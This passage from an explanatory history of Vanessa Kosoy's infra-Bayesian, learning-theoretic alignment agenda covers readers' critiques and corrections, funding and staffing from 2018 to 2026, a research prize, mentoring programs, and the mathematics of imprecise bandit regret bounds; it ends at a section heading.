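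The proposal's intelligence measure has a formal definition, and the bridge transform gives an exact meaning to the question of whether the AI would have run if someone had acted differently. Picking out the user is harder, because a programmer's parents and employer could also have prevented the AI from running. So could the inhabitants of another universe, if the AI believed it was in their simulation. The protocol therefore relies on physicalism to keep the malign prior in check. The 2021 article also assumed that the agent knows its own loss function, and left open how the bridge transform should work for an agent that is still learning it.

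Kosoy called the protocol the most promising route to alignment she knew, and an "(informal) demonstration" of what physicalism could do. The 2025 repair removed one obstacle, which was that an AI bound by the monotonicity principle could not adopt its user's wish that certain things never happen. Proving that the AI would learn the right values would still require regret bounds, which physicalism lacks.

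## 2021 to 2025: What readers understood, explained and corrected

The original infra-Bayesian posts were free to read, but in February 2023 David Matolcsi reported that, according to Kosoy, only three people in the world fully understood them. Matolcsi had a background in pure mathematics and had just spent more than three months studying the theory on a fellowship with Kosoy as his mentor, but he wrote that he was nowhere near understanding it in detail. When a reader asked who the third person was, after Kosoy and Appel, the only name suggested was Matolcsi's, with a question mark.

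### Readers who gave up

One reader gave up after four of the posts, and later opened another hoping for a summary, but it was very long and wasn't one. The reader had assumed that the posts described an established branch of mathematics, but searched for videos of conference talks about it, found none, and then realized that this was original research, explained for the first time. The reader's best guess was that the theory concerned a Bayesian model whose possible events were themselves Bayesian agents with incompatible priors.

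Another commenter corrected this guess in a few plain paragraphs that accurately explained what infradistributions are and how they help with nonrealizability. The commenter had forgotten why one can't just update every distribution in the set, and Kosoy explained that doing so causes the dynamic inconsistency in the urn example.

She also disagreed with the commenter's claim that the theory needed its new update rule to achieve its guarantees. She thought good learning algorithms mattered more in practice, and she had only recently begun to work on those. The mathematics of updating, which some readers had given up on, may therefore have been less essential than it looked.

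The difficulty also made the theory hard to judge from outside. A commenter asked one of the field's founders, who had often called other people's work unpromising, for an opinion on infra-Bayesianism. Kosoy said she had a concrete path to a theory of rational agents, but the commenter thought very few people could evaluate this. As a result, the theory had received little discussion, though those who did discuss it seemed impressed. The commenter didn't know whether the founder's general pessimism covered infra-Bayesianism or the founder had never looked at it.

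### Guides, lectures and a prize

Adam Shimi wrote a guide in January 2021, five months after the first technical posts. Kosoy and Appel answered all his questions, but he still wasn't sure he understood every proof. The posts rely on measure theory and functional analysis, and he wrote that he couldn't follow everything without switching between twenty Wikipedia pages.

His main simplification was to allow only finitely many outcomes, which turns the theory into geometry. In the urn, a probability distribution is a point whose three coordinates are the chances of red, black and yellow. The agent's belief is the line segment from (1/3, 0, 2/3) to (1/3, 2/3, 0). A bet is also a list of three numbers, such as (1, 0, 1) for a dollar on "red or yellow". Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives the bet's expected payoff at a point. The lowest expected payoff on a line segment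 is always at one of its ends. Here the ends give 1 and 1/3, so the guaranteed value is 1/3. An a-measure adds a fourth coordinate for *b*, the payoff in the excluded cases. This version leaves out agents that act forever, which require the harder mathematics of the original posts.

Kosoy also explained the theory on podcasts. In March 2021, AXRP (2021) introduced it as an answer to nonrealizability and to environments that predict the agent's choices. When Kosoy returned a year later to discuss physicalism, Filan began by asking her to go over the basics again.

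In 2022 Kosoy and her colleagues advertised a job for someone to communicate the theory. That year Thomas Larsen published a distillation, a rewriting of hard technical results so that more people can understand them. He concentrated on nonrealizability and Newcomb-like problems, including the version with a transparent box, where the theory fails. A skeptic later cited this example as evidence that infra-Bayesianism only returns what its designers put in, and decided not to study it in depth. The distillation had made it possible to raise this specific objection without first working through the whole sequence.

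John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, offered $500 in 2023 for an explanation of infra-Bayesianism in the language of game theory, and others added $980. Nobody submitted quite what he had asked for. He paid Matolcsi 75% of the total, $1,110, for an introduction without mathematics. Wentworth considered it the best conceptual explanation so far and the only one he had seen that didn't follow the original presentation. Its main gap was that it didn't connect the concepts to the formulas.

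In a correction, Kosoy noted that an agent that can predict every fourth bit of a sequence should not necessarily predict it correctly each time, because a wrong guess might make other bits easier to predict.

In his February review, Matolcsi advised people to wait for a more readable version of the sequence, which Kosoy had told him might appear within a few months. A series of video lectures on the wider agenda followed in October 2024, and Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* in 2025. Its motivating post, *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, appeared on May 1, 2025, nearly five years after the first technical posts.

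Diffractor and Vanessa have since added a notice to their introduction recommending that newcomers read Gelb instead. They describe their notation as obsolete and their presentation as not optimized for teaching. But some results appear only in their sequence, so anyone who needs them also has to learn the old notation.

### Matolcsi's review

Matolcsi described his review as mostly critical. He had chosen the theory because he was a mathematician and it was the most mathematical approach to alignment. He came to regard this as a poor reason, and suspected that other newcomers were making the same mistake. He didn't think Kosoy was, because he believed she would have worked on something else if she had thought it more important.

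His broadest doubt was whether a theory of ideal agents would help with real ones, though he granted that it sometimes can. Nobody could work out from Garry Kasparov's neurons how he would respond to the scholar's mate, a simple chess trap. But one can prove that perfect play avoids the trap, and Kasparov is close enough to perfect play to avoid it too.

Matolcsi expected the first dangerous AI to be much further from any ideal. He imagined it as about as capable as Napoleon and the physicist Edward Teller together, and able to copy itself. Napoleon had goals and sometimes changed his mind when he saw new evidence. Knowing the difference between Bayesian and infra-Bayesian reasoning would not have helped a British general predict his movements or his schoolteacher raise a more peaceful man.

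Kosoy replied to doubts of this kind in her overview, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, which appeared about two months later. She argued that an engineer who knows the concepts of heat, work and entropy can reason better about engines, even without calculating anything. She answered the objection that humans aren't really rational agents by noting that astronomers can sensibly talk about the sun's center of mass even though it isn't clear exactly which particles belong to the sun. She also thought it plausible that deep learning already does the kind of learning her theory is meant to describe.

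Thermodynamics became useful only once it described actual engines, so the comparison with engines assumes that Kosoy's theory describes actual AI systems, which is what Matolcsi questioned. This is the least answered of his objections. It would lose most of its force if deep learning approximates Kosoy's ideal, but the overview presents that only as a possibility and, like the 2018 agenda, gives low priority to investigating it.

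Matolcsi was surprised by how few results the theory had about agents. He found definitions, groundwork and conjectures, but very rarely a desirable property that one could prove for infra-Bayesian agents and not for AIXI. When he first saw the long formulas, he had assumed they solved a large part of the problems described at the start of the posts. He added that the output was impressive for two people working for a few years.

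Matolcsi and Kosoy argued about this again in the discussion of his introduction. He distinguished internal results, which matter to people already using a theory, from external ones, which answer questions that people had before the theory existed. Complex analysis has many beautiful internal theorems, but it earned its reputation by helping to prove facts about prime numbers. He counted the work on Newcomb's problem as external and most of the rest as internal. He thought outsiders overestimated the theory, and mentioned a group of young researchers who had asked him whether they could already use it to combine competing scientific theories into one model.

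Kosoy accepted part of this but thought the line between internal and external results was blurry. She argued that if the original problem is to create a mathematical theory of agents, and infra-Bayesianism is part of that theory, then its theorems are already partly external. A regret bound could even be so strong that any algorithm satisfying it would probably be a general intelligence, and nobody would call that result internal. She was also comfortable with a program that produces only internal results for a long time. Her argument explains why the early theorems may be worth proving, but outsiders can't use it to tell whether a program is succeeding slowly or failing. The later regret bounds are better evidence because they concern what an agent achieves.

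Matolcsi considered traps the most serious weakness of AIXI, and infra-Bayesianism doesn't address them. An agent might repeat one action forever because it fears that every other action is fatal, and so never find out whether it was right. He noted that Kosoy had plans for a separate theory of traps, but described them as unexplored ideas.

Kosoy developed one of these plans in her overview. Suppose the agent starts out knowing a few safe actions. By trying them it may discover more, and by trying those, still more. One could then compare its performance with the best policy that uses only actions it could discover this way. But an agent with a rich set of hypotheses can at best be approximately sure that an action is safe, and Kosoy expected that optimal behavior could not be guaranteed for an agent that sometimes takes risks.

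Matolcsi also noted that the theory does not fix AIXI's need for impossible computations or its very slow learning. Kosoy has been looking for a family of hypotheses that is rich enough for the real world but still practical to learn. Around the end of 2024 she reported interesting preliminary results and called the problem "still very much open".

Matolcsi thought the theory handled nonrealizability better than Bayesian learning does, but that nobody knew how much better. A reader asked whether an agent that plans for the worst would do worse than a Bayesian when nothing in its environment is hostile. Matolcsi answered on Kosoy's behalf that a proper Bayesian agent isn't available, because its hypotheses would have to describe the entire world. He wasn't convinced, because he suspected that an infra-Bayesian agent would also need impractically detailed hypotheses to do well.

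Matolcsi's doubt concerns a central part of the theory. A vague hypothesis is easy to state and likely to be true, but it leaves Murphy many options, so the guaranteed payoff may be too low to be useful. Regret bounds don't resolve the doubt, because they can't show that the real world has hypotheses that are both simple and informative.

He wrote "Hooray!" about the theory's success on Newcomb-like problems. A commenter was less impressed, and thought the modeler could just as well rule out by hand the cases where Omega is wrong instead of inventing Nirvana. Kosoy replied that a more general version of the theory does nearly that.

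Kosoy thought the commenter had missed a more important point. Philosophers usually discuss these problems as if the agent already knew the rules, but she was interested in an agent that has to learn them by playing repeatedly. An ordinary reinforcement learner can learn to take one box in the original problem, but it fails in some other games with predictors. An infra-Bayesian learner provably approaches the best possible reward in all such games that satisfy pseudocausality. Kosoy acknowledged that the definition of an infra-Bayesian learner specifies what the learner should achieve but doesn't provide a practical algorithm.

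Kosoy argued against expecting success on the transparent box problem, because it violates pseudocausality. An agent that sees something its hypothesis rules out has to discard the hypothesis, or it could never learn anything. The commenter expected more from a learning agent, but Kosoy suspected that this could be proved impossible.

Kosoy's husband, Marcus Ogren, then noticed that she had misdescribed physicalism, and she corrected herself in the thread. If the transparent game is repeated, a physicalist agent would take one box after all. It can still go wrong in more complicated cases. In one, the agent presses button A or button B and then plays Newcomb's game, and Omega fills the large box only if the agent would take one box whichever button it pressed. The physicalist may regard the version of itself that pressed the other button as "not really me" and therefore unpredictable, and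 so may take both boxes.

Matolcsi found the questions behind physicalism more interesting than the rest, but he thought the theory failed because of the monotonicity principle. The 2025 repair provides the alternative he had asked for, though it somewhat weakens the theory of learning.

Matolcsi's other reservations don't depend on that principle, so the repair doesn't address them. He doubted that the true physicalist hypothesis would be short, because it must include beliefs about the outputs of programs. Kosoy maintained that every agent needs such beliefs. Matolcsi also pointed out that few people had looked for attacks on physicalism similar to Christiano's simulation attack on AIXI. And he was uneasy that an agent with values over computations would see nothing wrong with simulating a person's life out of order, with a thousand years between one moment and the next.

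He reported that even the simplest examples were very hard to calculate, because the theory piles sets of distributions on top of sets of sets. He suggested that researchers try to answer the same questions without infra-Bayesian tools.

Matolcsi and Kosoy disagreed about what an aligned AI should do when it learns something strange about the universe. One of their examples was the Boltzmann brain, a mind that forms by chance from random fluctuations. An AI that maximizes human values might conclude that such minds matter more than anyone now alive. Matolcsi wanted an AI that would explain the discovery and then let people decide. This is close to corrigibility, an AI's willingness to accept human correction.

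Kosoy agreed that nobody should launch a powerful AI based on loose arguments about cosmology, but thought that working out the mathematics would clarify such questions better than philosophical debate. Her overview describes corrigibility as a rather unnatural concept and therefore hard to formalize. Matolcsi doubted that any proof could cover situations no human had imagined. He has the stronger case on this point for now, because Kosoy's proposal doesn't yet have a proof even for situations people have imagined.

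Matolcsi recommended that new researchers choose a problem and try to build their own theory before reading much about infra-Bayesianism. He thought they would probably fail but would then understand Kosoy's reasons better, and might find an easier route. He saw little evidence so far, beyond Kosoy's own intuition, that her approach was especially promising.

Kosoy hoped newcomers would build on her agenda rather than start from scratch. Nate Soares had argued that alignment researchers don't "stack", meaning that adding people to a research program doesn't help much. Kosoy answered in her overview that her agenda had many separate problems people could start on right away. Both positions are reasonable, but they can't both be the general rule. If every newcomer starts from scratch, nobody will supply the existing theory's missing proofs, and few people will be competent to criticize it.

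### Corrections to the 2023 overview

Kosoy wrote the overview partly because she kept having to explain in private conversations why the mathematics mattered. Matolcsi thanked her for it and called such a summary "sorely missing until now". Seven people, including Demski, Filan, Wentworth and Ogren, reviewed a draft and found errors. After publication, Kosoy marked further corrections in the text.

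A conjecture by Kosoy concerns inferring what an agent wants from its behavior. Multiplying all of an agent's utilities by the same positive number, or adding the same number to all of them, never changes its choices. The conjecture is that if one policy is optimal for two utility functions, the functions differ only in these ways, at least among futures that are the same for long enough. Her alignment proposal needs something like this because an AI that is supposed to learn its user's values must not find several incompatible answers.

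Frank_R, who had called himself a beginner in alignment theory in another comment, questioned the conjecture in two ways. The first was that squaring every utility leaves the best outcome unchanged. Kosoy replied that squaring can change the choice between gambles. A certain utility of 0.6 is better than an even chance of 0 or 1, but squaring reduces it to 0.36, while the gamble's expected utility stays at 0.5.

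Frank_R also suggested changing the utility of situations far from anything the agent would do. If a Go program rates some bizarre losing position at −1.01 instead of −1, its winning strategy should stay the same. Kosoy answered, "Good catch, the conjecture as stated is obviously false." The policy remains optimal even if one assigns zero utility to every future that follows an action the agent never takes.

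She proposed four possible repairs. One was to let utility depend only on what the agent observes, not on what it does. Another reader found a counterexample to that version. Suppose an agent wants to see the same signal as many times in a row as possible from the start. After *k* signals, one utility function gives 1 − 2^(−*k*) and another gives 1 − 3^(−*k*). Both assign higher utility to longer runs, and under suitable assumptions about the prior the same simple policy is best for both. An endless run has utility 1 under either function. A run of *k* signals falls short of this by 2^(−*k*) under the first and 3^(−*k*) under the second. The ratio between these shortfalls grows with *k*, so multiplying by a constant cannot turn one function into the other.

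The counterexample uses a very simple policy, whereas Kosoy cares most about highly intelligent agents. The reader suspected that the same difficulty would arise for such agents but couldn't find a concrete example. In a note in the overview, Kosoy now says that the conjecture is false as stated but that other versions might be true. Another of her repairs compares the two functions only on futures that the agent's own policy can lead to. She recognized that this might not be enough for the alignment proposal, since an AI meant to do better than its user will have to do things the user never would.

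Some objections were mistaken. In the comments on *The Learning Theoretic Agenda Status 2023*, the LessWrong copy of the overview, Frank_R disputed Kosoy's statement that every computable utility function is continuous, which means that two futures have nearly the same utility if they agree for long enough. Frank_R proposed a function that depends on whether a certain symbol ever appears in an endless sequence. Kosoy replied that no program can compute this function, because a program has to stop after a finite number of symbols and the symbol could still appear later. Frank_R agreed and posted a short argument for Kosoy's statement.

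Another commenter found a weakness in Kosoy's proposed measure of agency. An agent's score can never be much higher than the number of bits needed to describe its policy, but a short program can be an extremely powerful optimizer, for example if it searches for an astronomically long time. A powerful agent might therefore get a low score. Kosoy already knew about this problem. She considered the measure a toy model and expected a realistic one to take computing time into account.

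The other two corrections concern work that Kosoy had overlooked. She had proposed studying what she called unifilar MDPs. A Markov decision process (MDP) is a standard model in which the next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action. In a unifilar MDP, the agent doesn't see the state directly but could calculate it from its past actions and observations. Kosoy later found that researchers already called these regular decision processes, and that Ronca and De Giacomo had published work in 2022 on how to learn them.

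They had also run into the password problem, and avoided it by assuming that an agent acting at random has a good chance of reaching every state. She thought the assumption was too narrow but a useful starting point.

She had also asked for a single number that would determine how much experience a reinforcement learner needs. Such numbers exist for simpler kinds of learning, with proofs that no better measure is possible. Dylan Foster and colleagues had made significant progress on this question without her knowing.

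Neither correction credits a reader, and none of the LessWrong comments mentions this work. A footnote in the overview had warned that the part containing both problems was especially likely to miss known results, because the problems belong to ordinary reinforcement learning theory. Forum readers were good at checking a claim they could test from its definition alone, but there is no sign that they knew the academic literature better than Kosoy did. A journal would probably have sent the proposal to specialists who knew that literature better.

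Frank_R asked whether Kosoy and Appel planned to submit the infra-Bayesian results to a journal, because other researchers would then find them easier to cite. Papers in journals and conferences can have gaps too. Kosoy's overview relies on a paper by Tor Lattimore, Marcus Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane that uses a theorem without proving it and cites only a private communication. Lattimore sent her the proof when she asked, and she judged it valid.

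Kosoy's *Learning Theoretic Agenda Reading List* (2023), which she uses with the people she mentors, now includes Ronca and De Giacomo's paper and one by Foster and two colleagues. Appel later developed an infra-Bayesian version of Foster's theory.

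## 2018 to 2026: Who paid for the work and who joined it

Very few people have worked on the learning-theoretic agenda for a living. Kosoy wrote the 2018 agenda alone, and in 2026 her research group probably had three members. About ten charities, grant programs and government bodies have paid for the work. Several appear only in the acknowledgments of papers, which don't list amounts.

### From MIRI to the British government

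MIRI was the earliest funder. Kosoy mentioned in December 2018 that it paid for her research, and it was still among the funders thanked in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025). Neither statement includes an amount.

In 2021 David Manheim began setting up the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience (ALTER), an Israeli nonprofit for research and advocacy on humanity's long-term future. Kosoy joined its board, and the agenda became one of its projects. By mid-2022 ALTER had offered a job to a mathematician who would work on it. A page on ALTER's funding, EA Forum's *Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience*, was last edited in May 2024 and lists these grants:

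| Funder | Amount | Notes |
|---|---|---|
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $423,000 | Includes $23,000 from 2023 |
| FTX Future Fund | $320,000 | ALTER returned most of it |
| Lightspeed Grants | $316,900 | For learning theory |
| Effective Altruism Funds | over $150,000 | From its Long-Term Future Fund and its Infrastructure Fund |

The agenda received only part of this money, because ALTER also worked on infectious disease policy, the Biological Weapons Convention and salt iodization in Israel. Of the grants listed, only the Lightspeed grant was specifically for learning theory.

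The Future Fund belonged to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which went bankrupt in November 2022. In its year-end update, ALTER (2023) reported a settlement under which it gave back everything it had not spent or committed, about two-thirds of the grant. ALTER had enough cash to cover its core operations through 2024, but no money for further projects except in learning theory.

By then, a separate American project was managing the earlier funding for a researcher to work with Kosoy. Its legal sponsor was Ashgro, an organization that handles administration for small charitable projects. The project hired Gergely Szűcs, who was finishing his work on quantum mechanics. It seems to have started as the *ALTER (Affiliate Learning-Theoretic Employment and Resources) Project*, which had the same initials as the Israeli nonprofit. It later became the *Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL)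 Project*, with an address in Wilmington, Delaware.

The only published figure for what the agenda cost in a year comes from an undated request on the funding website Manifund, titled *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*. Kosoy asked for money to hire a third CORAL researcher for about a year, but the request raised nothing. She and Appel were then the whole team, and they had spent about $400,000 in the previous year. That money came from MIRI, the Long-Term Future Fund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) and a donor lottery. MIRI and the Long-Term Future Fund had made their grants to Kosoy personally. She didn't say how much each funder gave. Her 2025 paper with Appel lists most of the same funders, so the request probably dates from around that year.

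The charity Effective Ventures managed the donor lottery, in which people pool their donations and one of them, drawn at random, chooses where the money goes. The 2025 paper thanks the Effective Ventures Foundation, but it was presumably the lottery winner who decided to support the agenda.

The list of funders changed again in 2026. In March, *Stringological sequence prediction I* (Kosoy, 2026) thanked two British government bodies, ARIA and the AI Security Institute, as well as the Survival and Flourishing Corporation and Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving is the new name of Open Philanthropy, which had recruited reviewers for MIRI's papers ten years earlier. In August 2025, the AI Security Institute's Alignment Project had posted a list of research areas in learning theory that linked to Kosoy's 2023 overview. By October, *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy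 and Pathak, 2026) named only ARIA and Coefficient Giving. None of Kosoy's 2026 papers thanks MIRI or states how much any funder gave.

### Kosoy's posts and the size of the group

On her forum profile, Kosoy describes herself as research lead at CORAL, director of AI research at ALTER and a doctoral student in Shay Moran's group at the Technion, a university in Haifa. She says that her doctoral research and her work for the other two organizations "are one and the same". Her 2025 paper with Appel lists CORAL as his only affiliation.

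Before the Technion, Kosoy took a master's degree at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. Her thesis, *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), was about learning from repeated choices when each choice has a credal set over possible outcomes. Her advisor, Shai Shalev-Shwartz, co-wrote a machine learning theory textbook that she recommends in her 2023 overview.

Through the universities she had regular contact with specialists who knew the academic literature, which she had not had on the forum. In *Ambiguous Online Learning* (2025) she thanks Moran for suggesting that she look into "apple tasting", a known type of learning problem in which the learner finds out whether an apple is good only by eating it.

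Nobody has published a list of everyone who worked on the agenda, so the following estimates rely on job announcements, acknowledgments and Kosoy's descriptions of her team.

| Period | Regular researchers | Other contributors |
|---|---|---|
| 2018–2019 | 1 (Kosoy) | Appel, as an occasional co-author |
| 2020–2022 | 2 (Kosoy and Appel) | David Matolcsi, on a fellowship from late 2022 |
| 2023–2024 | 3 (with Szűcs, hired in 2023) | Scholars from the MATS program |
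| Around 2025 | 2 (Kosoy and Appel) | Marcus Ogren, who wrote up the repair of physicalism |
| 2026 | 2 or 3 (Kosoy, Vinayak Pathak and probably Appel) | At least one PIBBSS fellow |

### The $50,000 prize

In September 2022 ALTER offered $50,000 for the best substantial contribution to the agenda submitted before October 1, 2023. Kosoy organized the prize mainly to find researchers to hire, and ALTER promised to consider the winners for a job.

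The eight topics included infra-Bayesian logic, the behavior of learning agents in large populations, and reinforcement learning with traps. Contestants could submit a paper or a LessWrong post, alone or as a team. To win, they needed a new theorem that was difficult to prove, or an unexpected new definition with a range of natural properties. The announcement listed the main theorem of Kosoy's 2017 forecasting paper and a definition from *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* as examples of work that would have qualified when it was new. Staff, board members, people ALTER supported, judges, and the judges' close relatives and partners could not enter.

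Kosoy was to choose three finalists. Each judge on a panel would then give each finalist up to 4 points, for a maximum total of 16. If no finalist reached 12, nobody would win the main prize.

The organizers received only one entry, judged it insufficient, and did not award the prize. They had expected submissions to appear in a public section of the site, but a reader who looked there afterwards found none. Nobody identified the entrant or the entry's subject in the announcement's comments.

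The prize had a generous deadline, which one reader praised because other contests had often closed before people heard of them. But it asked outsiders to match some of the best results of Kosoy, the agenda's founder. One reader commented, "Sadly, I'm far from good enough to make any sort of meaningful contributions here." ALTER promised no mentoring, although Kosoy expected to be available to comment on well-written proposals and answer technical questions. She considered the lack of mentoring an advantage because it would identify people who could work independently.

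Help for contestants also came late. Kosoy published her overview of the agenda less than six months before the deadline, partly to help them. She published her reading list in November 2023, five weeks after the deadline.

General interest was much easier to find. That same month, ALTER asked people interested in mathematical approaches to alignment to fill in a form, which had received well over 100 responses by the end of December. The contrast suggests that the agenda's main difficulty was turning interested people into contributors, although a form takes only a few minutes to fill in and mathematical alignment is broader than Kosoy's agenda.

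### Scholars from MATS and PIBBSS

Mentoring worked better than the prize. MATS, a program that pairs newcomers with established alignment researchers, opened an agent foundations track in October 2023. MATS's *Agent Foundations* page lists Kosoy as the mentor and her agenda as the research project.

Hanna Gabor, one of Kosoy's scholars, published an article in May 2024 on "infra-Bayesian haggling", a proposal for agents that have to learn to deal with one another. Players in a repeated game start with hypotheses under which they expect high payoffs, and lower their expectations as the other players' behavior refutes these hypotheses. This approach did not exist when Kosoy wrote her overview, but in a later comment on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* she called it the most promising direction for systems of several agents.

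Ali Cataltepe, another MATS scholar, worked on string machines, Kosoy's framework for building complicated computations from simpler ones. Cataltepe found a way for the framework to account for how long a computation takes, which Kosoy described as "rather elegant". Her scholars also drafted a paper on a way to build large decision problems from smaller parts. It was unpublished when she wrote the comment, around the end of 2024, and she hoped they would finish it in 2025.

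In February 2025 Kosoy asked on the forum whether people would be interested in a mentorship program on her agenda. In January 2026 she invited applications to work with her at PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems), which runs a summer fellowship. That summer's work led to *Efficient Lempel-Ziv Prediction with the Run-Length BWT* (2026), published in November. It applies a technique from text compression to a kind of prediction algorithm Kosoy had introduced in March.

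The fellow therefore extended a new result of Kosoy's within eight months. Matolcsi had found infra-Bayesianism much harder to get into, and the difference in subject probably explains much of this. Algorithms for searching and compressing text are an established part of computer science, with textbooks and many specialists, and the fellow didn't need to master infradistributions first.

### Would more researchers have helped?

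In her 2023 overview, Kosoy wrote that progress had been "pretty good" for the hours invested, but that most of the work still lay ahead. She planned to put considerable effort into recruiting researchers over the following years. She rejected Soares's claim that alignment researchers don't "stack", because she saw plenty of problems they could work on in parallel.

About twenty months later, she wrote that the agenda still had more such problems than researchers, so the number of "(competent)" researchers remained the bottleneck. That qualifier brings her position closer to Soares's, because if very few people can do the work, an open invitation to join will not speed it up much, even when there are many problems to work on.

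The work mostly supports Kosoy. Gabor, Cataltepe and Szűcs worked on separate problems, and none had to wait for the others. If additional researchers could not add to the program's progress at all, it would not have produced their results.

But they don't show that the agenda could have absorbed many more people. Nearly all the newcomers worked under Kosoy, who was also writing papers, leading CORAL and studying for a doctorate. She could mentor only a few at a time, so the main limit may have been the number of available mentors. The short programs also added little to the permanent team, which around 2025 was again just Kosoy and Appel. The agenda never had more than about three regular researchers, so Soares's claim about larger programs remains untested here.

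Money was probably a smaller obstacle than finding suitable people, though it still mattered. The Manifund request for a third salary failed, but Pathak had joined CORAL by October 2026 with other funding. The first risk to the project that Kosoy listed in the request was failing to find a suitable person.

AI models have since done some of the work. In March 2026 Kosoy reported only minimal AI assistance with the core mathematics of her paper. By October, Kosoy and Pathak had spent months discussing their problem with OpenAI's models. The two researchers had proved, mostly by themselves, that a learner's regret over *T* rounds need not grow faster than about *T*^(2/3). Given their notes, GPT-6 Astra improved this bound to about √*T*. Over a million rounds, this lowers the bound from 10,000 to 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

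A reviewer of Kosoy's overview had already asked who was "thinking hard about what those armies of researchers are supposed to do", and suggested that automated researchers might solve the problems Kosoy had stated. Another commenter thought programs relying on automated research were more promising than theoretical work based on AIXI. The October paper fits the reviewer's view better, because the model improved a theorem within a problem that Kosoy and Pathak had already defined and partly solved. If models can do this regularly, the agenda will need fewer people to prove its theorems, but it will still need people to choose the problems and judge whether the answers matter for alignment.

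## 2024 to 2026: Regret bounds, papers and the first experiments

In 2023, Matolcsi complained that infra-Bayesianism had very few theorems about what agents achieve. Kosoy had already announced two regret bounds by then, but only in one sentence of a forum comment. Her master's thesis, *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, gave the proofs in May 2024, about two years after the comment. Most of its more than 160 pages are appendices with proofs. Several papers followed, and in 2026 a separate group tested the theory in software.

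### Bandits with credal sets

A multi-armed bandit is one of the simplest models of learning by trial and error. In each round, the agent picks one of several options, called arms after the levers of slot machines, and receives a reward. In the standard version, each arm's rewards follow a fixed but unknown distribution. In the adversarial version, the rewards may change from round to round. If this version has infinitely many arms, the theory applies only when the reward depends on the arm in some regular way, such as linearly.

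Kosoy gave each arm a credal set instead. If hypothesis *H* is true and the agent picks arm *x*, nature may draw the outcome from any distribution in the set *H*(*x*), and may choose differently each time in response to everything that has happened so far. The agent's regret over *N* rounds is

Regret under *H* is *N* times the highest expected reward that any arm guarantees under *H*, minus the agent's worst-case expected total reward under *H*.

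One of her examples is a city that sets its traffic lights once a day. One road leads from a residential district to the beach, another leads to the cinema, and a third crosses both. The expected number of leisure trips and the expected traffic on the third road are constant but unknown. Nobody can predict how residents will divide their trips between beach and cinema, because that depends on the weather, the films and even the lights. A hypothesis consists of the two expected values, and its credal set allows every division of the trips. In the worst case, all the leisure traffic takes the road with the longer wait, so some optimal plan always gives both junctions the same timing. The agent has to learn the two values to determine how long the lights should stay green.

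The older theories don't cover this case, because the daily traffic has no fixed distribution and the reward need not be a regular function of the timing, since drivers may suddenly change their habits when a red light gets too long. Kosoy's framework covers it, but with a weaker standard. An agent that earns only the guaranteed amount has no regret, even if it could have earned much more by noticing that the residents always go to the beach on Fridays.

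### The IUCB algorithm

Many bandit algorithms are variations on UCB, short for "upper confidence bound". UCB makes an optimistic estimate of each arm's reward and picks the arm with the highest one. If the estimate is right, the agent has found the best arm. If it is wrong, the agent soon finds out and lowers it. Kosoy's version, imprecise UCB or IUCB, applies the same idea to hypotheses:

1. Start with the full set of hypotheses.
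2. Among those that remain, find the one with the highest guaranteed reward, and the arm that achieves it.
3. Pull this arm repeatedly and average the outcomes, until the average clearly contradicts some of the remaining hypotheses.
4. Discard the hypotheses that are too far from the average, and return to step 2.

The agent is pessimistic about what nature will do within a hypothesis but optimistic about which hypothesis is true. This works because the most attractive hypothesis guarantees at least as much reward as the true one. If outcomes never contradict that hypothesis, the agent may believe something false forever, but it still receives at least the reward that the true hypothesis guarantees.

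The stopping rule in step 3 keeps the number of cycles small. After τ pulls, the random error in the average is about η/√τ, where η is a parameter of the algorithm. The agent continues until some remaining hypothesis is at least 2(*D*_Z + 1)η/√τ away from the hypotheses that fit the average exactly, where *D*_Z is the dimension of the space of hypotheses. It then discards every hypothesis more than η/√τ away from those that fit exactly. Each cycle therefore makes the set of hypotheses much thinner in some direction. Up to logarithmic factors, about *D*_Z² cycles are enough to make the set so thin that the remaining errors hardly matter.

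### What the bounds depend on

Kosoy proved that the regret of IUCB over *N* rounds is at most of the order of

*R* × (1/*S*) × *D*_Z² × *D*_W^(5/6) × √*N*,

leaving out logarithms and a term that does not grow with *N*. *D*_W is the number of linear conditions that a hypothesis places on the expected outcome. *R* measures how unevenly the mathematical description of the hypotheses stretches from one arm to another. *S* is the sine of an angle. The conditions define a flat surface that cuts through the space of possible outcomes, and *S* is small if the surface only grazes the edge of that space. A tiny error in the position of such a surface can change the credal set a great deal.

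The second bound grows only with the logarithm of *N*. It applies if there is a gap *g*, which means roughly that a false hypothesis can't mislead the agent for long. Whenever a hypothesis looks at least as attractive as the true one but recommends a worse arm, the outcomes it allows for that arm must differ by at least *g* from those the true hypothesis allows. The regret is then at most of the order of

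*R*² × (1/*S*²) × *D*_W^(5/3) × *D*_Z⁴ × ln *N* / *g*.

The logarithmic bound is less useful than it looks because the factor in front of the logarithm can be very large. When Kosoy applied the bound to repeated two-player games with unknown payoffs, this factor was the number of pairs of moves raised to the power 17/3, which is about 2,600 when each player has two moves. Existing adversarial algorithms have a bound of the order of √(2*N*) over *N* rounds of the same game, so ignoring other constants, the new bound is lower only after more than a billion rounds.

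She also proved lower bounds, which no algorithm can beat, to find out whether the strange parameters are necessary. Some dependence on *R* and *S* is unavoidable. A bound proportional to √*N* must grow at least as fast as the cube root of *R* and almost as fast as 1/√*S*. IUCB's bound is proportional to *R* and 1/*S*, so there is room for improvement. She did not know whether *D*_W was necessary. For the special case of ordinary linear bandits, the thesis gives a bound proportional to the square of the dimension, although an older algorithm achieves one proportional to the dimension.

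IUCB's hypotheses have to be equations, such as "the expected number of trips is 0.6". For inequalities, such as "at least 0.6", a lower bound shows that regret in *D* dimensions may have to grow as fast as *N*^((*D*−3)/(*D*−1)). In 21 dimensions that is *N*^0.9, almost as fast as if the agent learned nothing. This is a significant restriction for a theory of incomplete hypotheses, because vague knowledge often takes the form of inequalities.

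### The decision-estimation coefficient

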